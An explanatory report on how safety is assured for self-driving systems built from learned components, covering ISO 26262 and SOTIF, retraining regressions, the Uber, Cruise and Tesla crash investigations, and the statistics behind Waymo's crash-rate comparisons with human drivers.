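# Safety assurance of self-driving systems built from learned components

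## How self-driving systems are built and what it means to assure them

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle with no person at the controls. The system steers, accelerates, brakes, monitors the road and responds to what happens there, while a person still chooses the destination. Much of today's driving software consists of learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on large datasets rather than from rules written by programmers. Safety assurance is the work of showing, with evidence that outsiders can check, that such a system is safe enough for public roads. The car industry's established method for this work begins with written requirements and is poorly suited to learned components.

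### One scene through the software

Suppose a car is travelling at 17 miles per hour along a street when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van parked at the kerb. The car's cameras record images, its lidar units time the reflections of laser pulses to measure distance, and its radar units measure distance and relative speed. While the van hides the pedestrian, the sensor data contain little or no trace of a person. The pedestrian first appears as a few pixels and laser returns at the van's edge.

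Perception software turns these raw data into a description of the surroundings. It combines the readings from the different sensors (sensor fusion) and outputs a list of objects, each with a type, position, size and speed. An entry might read "pedestrian, nine metres ahead, moving left at walking pace". Detectors usually attach a confidence score to each entry, and the developers choose the score above which a half-hidden shape counts as a person.

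Prediction software takes this list and forecasts how each road user will move over the next few seconds, often as several possible paths with a probability for each. For example, the pedestrian might stop at the edge of the van or keep walking across the lane. Planning software then chooses the car's path, with a position and speed for each moment ahead. Control software converts the path into brake pressure and steering angle. These tasks run on different timescales. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, separates functions that act within milliseconds, such as braking for an emerging hazard, from functions that act over seconds, such as choosing a lane. At 17 miles per hour, the car travels about three quarters of a metre during a delay of a tenth of a second.

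Machine learning became established in perception before the other tasks. Dmitri Dolgov, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, told the venture capital firm a16z that transformers, the neural networks behind large language models, extended its use well beyond perception. He compared traffic to a sentence, because each road user's next position follows closely from the last one but also depends on the whole context. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), learned software in the company's current cars fuses the sensor data, predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. Control is the stage that generally still uses conventional code.

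A Waymo car faced almost exactly this situation in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), records that a child ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV, near an elementary school at drop-off time, and that the car struck the child, who had minor injuries by Waymo's account. NHTSA opened an investigation. Waymo said its technology detected the child "as soon as they began to emerge" (Good Morning America, 2026), and told CBS News that the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact. If that account is right, perception worked, and the open planning question is how fast a car should pass double-parked vehicles near a school when nobody is in view yet.

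### Modular, end-to-end and mixed designs

A system that works in the stages just described, with separate components and readable outputs between them, has a modular design. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that this design appeals to engineers because each component has a clear objective and fails in fairly interpretable ways. Its weakness is in the connections between components. A team may tune its detector to a score that has little bearing on planning, and an object list omits much of what the sensors recorded. If the list gives a pedestrian's position and speed but not the turn of the head toward the car, the planner cannot use the head movement in its decisions.

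An end-to-end system avoids the problem by training one model to turn sensor data into a path or into steering and braking commands. The term once meant a single network that turned camera images directly into steering. Guan and colleagues point out that many systems now called end-to-end keep intermediate outputs, such as object lists or maps of occupied space, but are trained jointly toward the final plan, which is why the term still applies. Tesla and the British company Wayve both describe their systems as end-to-end. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, as saying that Tesla's older modular software was much easier to debug, but that putting human values into code had proved "really difficult".

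Waymo's design combines separate components with end-to-end training. One learned component fuses camera, lidar and radar data quickly and precisely, which matters when someone appears from behind a van. A slower vision-language model with broader knowledge handles strange scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. A decoder uses both outputs to produce predictions and a path, and a separate validation layer on the car checks the path. The same underlying model also serves Waymo's simulator. During training, error signals run backward through all the learned parts. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov has said that "end-to-end" describes this way of training and not an architecture.

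For assurance, it is useful to distinguish self-driving systems by whether anyone can inspect what passes between their parts. Waymo's engineers can test perception by itself by comparing its object list with the objects that were actually in the scene, which Understanding AI reports is one of the company's reasons for keeping separate modules. But Waymo also passes learned embeddings between its components, and checking the object list does not test these strings of numbers, whose meaning nobody assigned. Waymo also has a commercial interest in contrasting its modular system with end-to-end ones. One of its vice presidents told Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' single end-to-end systems introduce risks. Understanding AI suggests that both sides may exaggerate the difference, and notes that Wayve's own diagram contains a "safety expert sub-system".

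### Where a system may drive, and two ways to test it

Developers try to show that a car is safe within a limited operational design domain: the roads, places, speeds, times of day and weather for which they designed its system. A robotaxi's domain might be the surface streets of a single city in any weather except snow. The EU regulation covers vehicles in a predefined area, vehicles on a fixed route between two hubs, and automated parking. It also provides for a "minimal risk manoeuvre", in which the car stops safely, for example when it reaches the boundary of its domain.

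The domain narrows what a developer has to test, but still leaves a lot of variation. Every urban domain includes pedestrians behind vans, and a list of streets and weather conditions does not specify what those pedestrians will wear, carry or do.

Developers test driving software in two ways. In an open-loop test, they feed the system recorded driving and compare its output with what the human driver did, commonly by measuring the average distance between the two paths. The system's output doesn't change the recording. If the planner would have braked half a second late for a pedestrian, the next frame still shows the view from the human driver's car, which braked on time. The delay therefore has no effect on later frames, and the test records only a small error.

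In a closed-loop test, on a track, on a road or in simulation, the late braking leaves the car closer to the pedestrian and moving faster than if it had braked on time, and the planner has to cope with a position that its own mistake created. Such positions may be rare in the training data because good drivers seldom get into them, and Guan and colleagues describe how errors then compound until the car leaves its route or collides. Closed-loop simulations can be non-reactive, where other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does, or reactive, where they respond to the car according to a model of how people behave.

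### How car makers show that a system is safe

The usual standard of safety for road vehicles is the absence of unreasonable risk. This standard tolerates some risk, so how strict it is depends on what counts as unreasonable. The EU regulation defines unreasonable risk as a risk to occupants and other road users that is greater than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the rules require manufacturers to demonstrate that a system poses no unreasonable risk, and the system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

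The main engineering standard is ISO 26262, first published in 2011 and revised in 2018. Engineers who follow it first list hazards, meaning events or states of the car that could lead to a crash. They rate each hazardous event by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how easily someone could still avert the harm. The ratings combine into an integrity level from A to D, and D calls for the most rigorous development. For each hazard they write a safety goal, then break it into requirements for functions, subsystems and finally individual pieces of hardware and software.

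In an invented example, the hazard is that the car keeps its speed with a person in its path, and the safety goal is that it brakes in time. Engineers turn this goal into a specific requirement for each component. The brakes might have to reach full force within 0.2 seconds of a command, and the perception system might have to report every pedestrian within 40 metres in 0.3 seconds. Engineers draw the development process as a V. Requirements become more detailed down the left arm, programmers write the code at the bottom, and testers work up the right arm, checking each level of the finished product against the requirements at the same height.

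Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, reduce the standard's philosophy to the principle that sufficiently rigorous development brings the remaining risk from software failure down to an acceptable level. The standard recommends 83 methods by their count, including coding rules, design reviews and several kinds of test, but sets no permitted error rate for software. The result is a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. A traditional safety case lists the hazards, traces each one to the code that handles it, and includes the test results and the reasons for believing the list of hazards is complete enough.

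ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a failed memory chip or a programming mistake, that put part of the system into a wrong state and make the car do something nobody intended. But a detector can run exactly as its developers built it, on perfect hardware, and still miss a person in a dark coat against a dark van. The detector has no fault but isn't good enough at its task in those conditions, which is called a performance insufficiency.

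A second standard, ISO 21448, covers these cases as "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes SOTIF as addressing hazards from "correct but inadequate function". These hazards arise differently from those caused by faults. Zeller, in *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, describes a weakness that lies dormant until a triggering condition, such as low sun or an odd posture, turns it into hazardous behaviour. EU law makes the same division, using "functional safety" for freedom from risks caused by faults and "operational safety" for freedom from risks caused by inadequate function. It gives false and missed detections as examples of the latter risks.

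SOTIF sorts the situations a car may meet by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. To shrink both the known and unknown hazardous groups, engineers first search for new hazardous situations through analysis, simulation and road testing. They then change the system, or restrict its domain, until the known ones no longer lead to unreasonable risk. Developers can count only the hazardous situations they know about, so any statement about how many others remain has to rest on indirect evidence, such as how rarely new ones still turn up. ISO 21448 also requires acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, but it leaves the developer to choose and defend the figures.

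### Where learned components break the method

The perception requirement in the invented example contains the word "pedestrian", so it can't be broken down into more detailed requirements. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, ask, "What is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" Nobody can write one that covers a child in a costume, a person pushing a bicycle and a worker half inside a manhole but excludes a poster of a person on the side of a bus. People learn such categories partly from examples, and developers also use examples to teach them to software, an approach Zeller calls "specification by example".

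A written requirement covers every input it applies to, including inputs nobody has thought of, while a training set covers only the images in it. Those images may include very few of the situations that matter most for safety, since such situations are often rare. Training also cannot replace verification, because it fits the model to the same examples that would have to serve as the standard. Salay and colleagues concede that learning may be the only workable way to build perception, but they do see room for partial specifications. A rule that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall can filter out some false detections, and developers can write exact requirements for the data even where they cannot write them for the component.

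Reviewers cannot fall back on reading the code either. In conventional software, an inspector can find the lines that implement a requirement and follow their logic. A neural network's behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights, none of which corresponds to a requirement. Salay and Czarnecki estimated how many of the standard's methods each obstacle rules out, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. By their estimate, the lack of a specification rules out about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods. The lack of readable code rules out about three quarters of the verification methods but hardly affects testing. A deep network that detects pedestrians has both problems, so it loses at least about three quarters of the verification methods and about half of the testing methods, and the remaining assurance has to come mostly from testing.

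Those estimates predate the 2018 edition of ISO 26262. Newer guidance also exists for AI in vehicles, notably ISO/PAS 8800, which *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes as extending both older standards. Meanwhile, the industry has gone against one early recommendation. Salay and colleagues advised that ISO 26262 should not encourage end-to-end learning, because it leaves no separate units to assign requirements to.

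Retraining a learned component can break behaviour that was correct before. If a detector misses people behind vans, the developer typically adds examples and trains it again, which can change every weight. Fixes to ordinary code are easier to review because reviewers can trace which other parts depend on the changed lines. Training results also vary when the data stay the same. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. Both were right on 78.3% of the test images, yet they differed on 10.4% of them. If those differences split evenly, replacing one classifier with the other would cause new errors on about 5% of the images without changing the overall score. In another comparison, a training method that keeps the new model close to the old one where the old one was right reduced such errors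 from 6.4% to 2.4% of images.

Driving software shows the same effect. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) retrained two research planners on new driving logs, one group of scenarios at a time, and tested them in closed-loop simulation before and after. In one run, the original planner passed 32 of 56 scenarios. After the update, it failed 19 of those 32 and passed 4 that it had failed before. Open-loop error would not have reliably revealed this kind of decline. Across 12 runs with that planner, open-loop error improved after the update in half, while closed-loop scores got worse in all 12. These were research models, and the result depends heavily on the retraining method. When the team mixed stored examples from earlier groups into the other planner's training, the updated planner in one run failed only one scenario that it had passed before and passed two that it had failed.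 Retraining therefore doesn't always do damage, but a developer can find out only by testing the whole range of scenarios again.

Updating one part of a system can also degrade another part that hasn't changed. In end-to-end systems, the planner learns to use the particular internal codes that its perception model produces. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, describe how a new perception model can change those codes and make an unchanged planner drive worse. They repaired most of the harm with a small translation layer between the two, which preserved over 91% of the original driving score in their hardest test. The evidence in a safety case therefore applies to one version of the software, and the developer has to argue each time how much of it carries over to the next.

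### Four views and the questions that divide them

Engineers, companies and regulators have responded to this breakdown in four ways. Some would judge the whole car by its driving record, arguing that enough miles with few enough crashes show it is safe, however its software works. Others would rebuild the safety case from the learned components up, replacing the missing specification with data requirements, measured error rates and checks during driving. A third group would leave the learned driver unproven but impose fixed limits on it, using simple rules that block dangerous commands and can be verified by conventional methods. Finally, some developers rely on very large-scale simulation, where they can train and test the complete system on a far larger number of dangerous situations than any fleet will meet on the road.

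Few developers hold to one of these views alone, and Waymo's practice draws on several. Where the views conflict, the disagreement comes down to four questions:

- Do component scores and open-loop scores predict how the car drives? An argument that starts from the components needs them to.
- Does performance in past tests and past miles carry over to rare events, new cities and new software versions? Both the driving record and simulation depend on it.
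- Do the driving model and the checks around it fail together? Fixed limits give little protection if the same missed pedestrian defeats both.
- Is a lower crash rate than that of human drivers enough, or can a car that passes this test still pose an unreasonable risk to some people or in some situations?

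## How an error in one component becomes a crash

A mistake in perception or prediction harms someone only if the rest of the software turns it into a dangerous movement of the car. Many mistakes never lead to such a movement, but in some crashes one component was wrong and nearly all the others worked as designed. To judge how a component's error rate affects safety, engineers need to know which of its errors the later stages pass on.

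### The routes an error can take

Perception software can be wrong about whether an object exists, about its state (position, speed and direction) or about its class. In *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) adopt this division from earlier work. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the planner treats the space as free and the car keeps its speed. If the detector reports one that isn't there, the car brakes unnecessarily and the driver behind may run into it. Lowering the confidence score needed to count a shape as a person reduces missed pedestrians but increases these "ghost" objects. Hoss and colleagues note that UL 4600, a voluntary safety standard for autonomous products, calls for developers to report both error rates.

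Errors in a road user's estimated state or class cause harm by making the forecast of its movement wrong. Suppose a pedestrian walks toward the lane at 1.5 metres per second and perception software reports 1.0. The forecast for three seconds ahead is then 1.5 metres short, which can be enough to place the pedestrian at the kerb when they will be in the lane. A wrong class can spoil the forecast even when the position and speed are exact, because the prediction depends on the class. For example, prediction software predicts that a cyclist in a traffic lane will ride along it and that a pedestrian will cross it.

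Correct information can also arrive too late. At 45 miles per hour, a car travels ten metres in half a second, about a third of the distance it needs to stop under firm braking. The same delay matters much less when the information concerns a parked car on the far side of the road. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) proposes a perception score that weights errors by how much they matter for safety.

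Planning errors can compound in a closed loop, because even a small deviation can take the car into positions that are rare in its training data. Suppose a planner makes ten decisions a second, each with a 0.1% chance of being wrong. In a 30-second open-loop test, every decision starts from the human driver's recorded path, so the expected number of wrong decisions is 300 × 0.001, or 0.3. In the worst case for a closed loop, the first wrong decision takes the car outside its training data and every later decision is wrong too, which raises the expected number to about 41. In general, with an error rate ε and T decisions, the open-loop figure is εT and the worst-case closed-loop figure is roughly εT²/2 as long as εT is small, so doubling the length of the drive roughly quadruples the number of closed-loop errors. Real planners often recover from small deviations, and developers can add examples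 of recovery to the training data, so the actual number of errors usually falls between the two figures.

### Why it matters how long an error lasts

Perception software processes new sensor data many times a second, so a single missed frame rarely matters, but a run of them does. Two detectors with the same score can differ greatly in how often such runs occur.

Suppose a detector processes ten frames a second and misses a pedestrian in 1% of them. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in every frame for a full second is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which is so small that it would never happen in any fleet.

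A second detector also misses 1% of frames, so a test that counts frames gives both detectors 99%. But half of the second detector's misses come from a small group of pedestrians, 0.5% of the total, whom it never recognises, perhaps because they use wheelchairs or carry large boxes. The chance that it misses a randomly chosen pedestrian for a full second is therefore 0.5%. If a car with this detector passes 1,000 pedestrians in a day, it fails to recognise about five of them for as long as they are in view.

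Real detectors are probably closer to the second case than the dice model suggests. Frames a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same coat against the same background in the same light, so whatever caused one miss is usually still there in the next frame. The frame-by-frame score doesn't measure whether misses occur in a row. To estimate the risk, a tester has to follow each object through time and record the longest gap in detection.

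### How later stages absorb errors

Short gaps in detection are fairly easy to fill. Most systems include a tracker, which links detections of the same object from frame to frame and can briefly estimate the object's position when a detection is missing. If the tracker can do this for three frames in a row, a system using the first detector loses a pedestrian only after four consecutive misses, which have a probability of 10⁻⁸ in any given four frames. The tracker cannot help with pedestrians whom the second detector never detects, because it needs an initial detection to start tracking.

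Planning also absorbs errors. The planner replaces its plan many times a second, so a ghost object that lasts for one frame might cause a tenth of a second of moderate braking and slow the car by less than one mile per hour. An error of 20 centimetres in a pedestrian's position makes no difference if the car passes with a metre to spare. Missing a pedestrian who is walking away from the road wouldn't change the plan.

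These protections also delay the system's response to real objects. Developers can filter out most false detections that last a single frame by requiring an object to appear in three consecutive frames before the software reports it. But this rule delays the first report of every real pedestrian by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 45 miles per hour travels four metres. In one fatal crash, the last step in the chain of events was a much longer delay of this kind, which the developers had added to guard against false alarms.

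### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 45 miles per hour with a safety operator in the driver's seat. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. She was more than 100 metres away, and the car could have stopped in well under half that distance.

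The software kept detecting Herzberg until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. It estimated an object's motion from its tracking history (its earlier positions), and Uber's design discarded that history whenever the object's class changed. Herzberg's class changed repeatedly, and after each change the software usually forecast that she would stay where she was. When a class lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software forecast that she would travel along the lane she was in, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. She was walking across the road toward the car's lane, and until just before the crash neither forecast put her in the car's path.

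The table follows the sequence in NTSB's data. The last column compares each component with Uber's design as NTSB describes it, because NTSB does not give a formal specification for each component.

| Seconds before impact | Output of the software | Comparison with the design |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects an object; class "vehicle", not in the car's path | Detection worked; the class was wrong |
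| 5.2 | Lidar detects an unknown object; forecast: stationary | The tracker treated it as a new object with no history, as designed |
| 4.2 to 2.5 | Class switches between "vehicle" and "other", then becomes "bicycle"; forecast switches between stationary and moving along the next lane | Classes were wrong; tracking and prediction followed the design |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, stationary, partly in the car's lane; the planner steers around it | Planning was correct for a stationary object |
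| 1.2 | "Bicycle" in the car's path; emergency; braking held back for one second | As designed |
| 0.2 | Alert to the operator and a gradual slowdown | As designed |

Uber's engineers had defined an emergency as a situation that called for harder or more abrupt braking than they normally allowed. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that it feared false alarms would otherwise cause extreme manoeuvres. After that second, the software braked to its limit only if this could still prevent the collision. In this case braking could not prevent it, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

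When that second began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Police calculated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it from 43 miles per hour in about 21 metres if the brakes took hold at once. Full braking at that moment would probably have prevented the impact or made it much slower.

The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies told the NTSB that the systems' radars could interfere with each other and that the brake module could not rank competing commands. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, the factory system avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movement, because the slowing car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so these results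 are the best the brake could have achieved.

The operator had been looking at her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of risks among the contributing factors. In a car with no operator, there would have been no one to make up for the software's errors. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its class changes, and to brake even when braking can only soften an impact. Uber told investigators that the new version would have begun braking more than four seconds before the crash (Fortune, 2019). If so, the sensors had supplied enough data, and the software lost the crucial information between classifying the pedestrian and forecasting her path.

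### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

The crash that ended Cruise's driverless service in San Francisco began on 2 October 2023, when another driver, in a Nissan, hit a pedestrian who had stopped in the Nissan's lane while crossing against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. Cruise (2024) released an analysis by Exponent, an engineering firm it had hired, with many passages redacted. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash.

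Perception and prediction initially worked well. The robotaxi's software detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan, and its forecasts for the two became consistent with a collision between them. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, a safety engineer's reconstruction from the published reports, Koopman (2024) places this moment 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit the pedestrian. The planner worked as designed, but it was designed to check whether either of them would cross the robotaxi's path, not whether they might hit each other, so it made no use of the most important forecast in the scene.

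The Nissan hit the woman 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. The robotaxi's software classified and tracked her only intermittently as she tumbled over the Nissan's bonnet and roof. She landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The software first commanded braking 0.25 seconds before impact, when it detected something in the space ahead, and the robotaxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour.

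Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman objects that the car had enough time and had driven without caution. While she was crossing its lane, it sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour because a learned predictor forecast that she would be clear in time. Exponent's own stopping calculation supports Koopman's claim that the car had enough time. A brake command as late as 0.78 seconds before contact would have prevented the impact, and the Nissan had struck her 2.1 seconds before that deadline. However, the robotaxi's planner did not treat a collision in the next lane as a danger to its own lane.

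A safety function then made the woman's injuries worse. Cruise explained in its recall filing that after a collision its cars either stayed where they were or pulled over out of traffic, depending partly on the point of impact. The collision detector determined that point from the latest tracking data. Just before contact, the lidar sensors had a clear view of only the woman's raised leg, and the tracking data placed her beside the car. The detector therefore reported a side impact, although the car had hit her with its front bumper and run over her.

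The car then behaved as designed. It was programmed to respond to a side impact by pulling over into the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not classify the spot as a place to stop. The car stood still for less than a tenth of a second, then moved off and dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. If the software had located the impact correctly, the car would have made an emergency stop.

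Koopman classifies these failures as functional insufficiencies, which ISO 21448 covers. He recommends that after a collision, a car wait briefly for remote staff to assess the scene before it moves. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles.

Later stages also compensated for several errors in this crash. When the software lost track of the pedestrian, it still braked, because it treated an unidentified object in the road as a possible person. After the impact, it treated everything other than a vehicle as a pedestrian, so Exponent ruled out the lost classification as a cause of the dragging. The woman's body eventually made a wheel slip, and the software that monitored the wheels for malfunctions forced a stop. That software had no information that a person was under the car. According to Koopman, the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

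Uber's software had the opposite default and assumed that an unknown object would stand still. The classifiers in both cars failed to identify a person. In Tempe that error led to a wrong forecast, while the car in San Francisco at least began to brake. A classifier would get the same test score in either car, because the score doesn't depend on what the next component does with an "unknown" label.

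### Tesla's software in low visibility

A US investigation that began in October 2024 concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which relies on cameras alone and requires a driver to supervise it. Glare, fog or dust can degrade the camera images, so Tesla's cars have a runtime monitor (software that checks the driving system while it drives) that is meant to detect degraded images and warn the driver.

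NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the regulator reviewed, the monitor either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the regulator revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The same glare can therefore hide a car from the driving software and go undetected by the monitor, leaving the driver with no warning that either has failed.

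Tesla began developing an update to the monitor in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla has also said that a newer way of reading the cameras, "direct photon-counting", eliminates the degradation from glare, but in March 2026 NHTSA did not know which cars had it. The count of nine crashes may also be too low, because NHTSA says gaps in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting for part of the period.

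On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). Nobody outside Tesla can yet say whether the monitor met its specification. On 2 July, NHTSA asked Tesla for the monitor's thresholds, its counts of correct, missed and false detections, and the time between an obstruction coming into view and the warning (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). It also asked what Tesla had changed to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and why a 2024 update had turned a red warning yellow and removed its chime. Tesla's answers were due by 12 August 2026. When NHTSA sent the request, it still called the problem an "alleged defect" and had not ordered a recall.

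## The case for judging the whole car by its driving record

An outsider can judge a whole car by its driving record using only the number of crashes and miles driven. By contrast, NHTSA cannot judge Tesla's visibility monitor without data from inside the company.

The best argument for this approach is that a crash rate covers everything that affects safety. It reflects the sensors, the learned components, the maps, the remote staff and the maintenance, and how later stages absorb or worsen earlier errors. Nobody has to specify what counts as a "pedestrian" first, and the method works equally well for modular and end-to-end systems. Hazards that engineers never listed count too, in proportion to how often they cause crashes. Over enough miles, a crash rate would distinguish Uber's handling of unknown objects from Cruise's, which a detector's score cannot do. Smart Cities Dive quotes Jonathan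 Adkins, who heads the US Governors Highway Safety Association, as wanting the technology "judged by consistent data collected over millions of miles" and not by one viral video.

### How many miles are enough

Suppose every mile carries the same small chance r of a death, whatever happened on earlier miles. The chance of driving N miles with no death is then (1 − r)^N, which is very close to e^(−rN). If a fleet with rate r would have less than a 5% chance of such a clean record, statisticians conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower than r. Setting e^(−rN) equal to 0.05 gives the number of miles:

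N = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3.0 / r

US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and at that rate the formula gives about 275 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The formula gives far fewer miles for more frequent events, with 3.9 million for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. All these figures are minimums because they assume that none of the events being measured occur. A single death raises the 275 million miles to about 435 million.

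The same report gives a much larger figure, 8.8 billion miles, for measuring the death rate to within 20%. Chance alone makes a count of x deaths vary by about √x, so a 95% interval extends 1.96√x on either side of the count, or 1.96/√x as a fraction of it. That fraction is 0.2 when x is 96, and a fleet with the human death rate would drive 8.8 billion miles before 96 people had died.

A regulator who only wants to know whether the cars are safer than human drivers doesn't need that precision, and the distance required depends on how much safer they are. If the true death rate is 20% below the human one, Kalra and Paddock find that a fleet needs 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of showing that it is safer and 11 billion for an 80% chance. If the true rate is 80% lower, the fleet has a 55% chance of driving 275 million miles without causing a death, which would be enough to show it.

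Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove a car is safe by test driving alone before they release it. The software researcher Derek Jones objected on an engineers' mailing list that the 100 cars in their calculation was an arbitrary number, and that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the two calculations concern different decisions. Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow a vehicle onto the roads in large numbers. Jones's fleet would already be on the roads, and its record would show whether allowing it there had been justified.

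### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo is the only operator with enough published miles for a serious test. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars had on surface streets in these cities with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

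| Outcome of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 58 | 3 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 437 | 80 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 1,024 | 183 | 82% (79–85%) |

The rates and percentages are Waymo's, and the crash counts are calculated from them. For example, Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than the human benchmark, a 94.82% reduction. Dividing 55 by 0.9482 gives 58 expected crashes, so about three occurred. The city figures are consistent with one in Phoenix, two in San Francisco and none elsewhere. The intervals in the table use the same exact Poisson method that Waymo uses for its crash rates, and they treat the human benchmark as known. Waymo's own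 intervals for the reductions also account for random variation in the human data, but this makes almost no difference because humans have driven billions of miles in these cities.

With only three crashes, the estimate is sensitive to small changes in the count. Three more would have lowered the reduction from 95% to 90%. Waymo also counts a crash as serious only when a police report confirms it, and marks the case "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication. The lower end of the interval shows that the reduction would still be large if a few of these unknown cases turned out to be serious. The injury and airbag figures are based on many more crashes and are much more stable.

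Waymo does not report deaths separately because, it says, it has not yet driven enough miles to detect a statistically significant difference in deaths alone. Under the mileage rule, even a record with no deaths over 271.3 million miles would have fallen just short of showing with 95% confidence that the fleet was safer than the 2013 national rate. At that rate, about three deaths would be expected over that distance, and the chance of none would be 5.2%.

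The size of the reduction also depends on the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected. The reduction was smallest for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with 169 expected, and these now make up almost half of all Waymo's injury crashes. Other drivers probably caused many of them by hitting a Waymo car from behind, which its software can do little to prevent.

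### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The human crash rate is harder to calculate than Waymo's own. The company starts with police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties it serves. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, which excludes freeways. It then weights each small area of a city by how much its own cars drive there. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and split their driving evenly between the two. Their average is four, but if Waymo does 80% of its driving downtown and the rest in the suburbs, the fair benchmark is 5.2.

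Police records miss many crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate in its any-injury benchmark to account for a federal estimate that drivers fail to report 32% of injury crashes. Without this correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be roughly 74% lower. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag and serious-injury crashes, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are on those measures.

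Another choice is whether to count crashes or crashed vehicles. When two human drivers collide, police record one crash but two crashed vehicles. A robotaxi that collides with a car outside its fleet adds only one vehicle to the fleet's total. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles for both its fleet and human drivers. US drivers in 2022 had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing a robotaxi fleet's crashed-vehicle rate with the national crash rate would overstate the fleet's risk relative to human drivers by about 70%.

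Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo still cannot adjust for the hour because the official mileage figures are annual averages. The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, such as when a stopped robotaxi makes two other drivers swerve into each other. It omits them because police data omit them for human-driven cars too.

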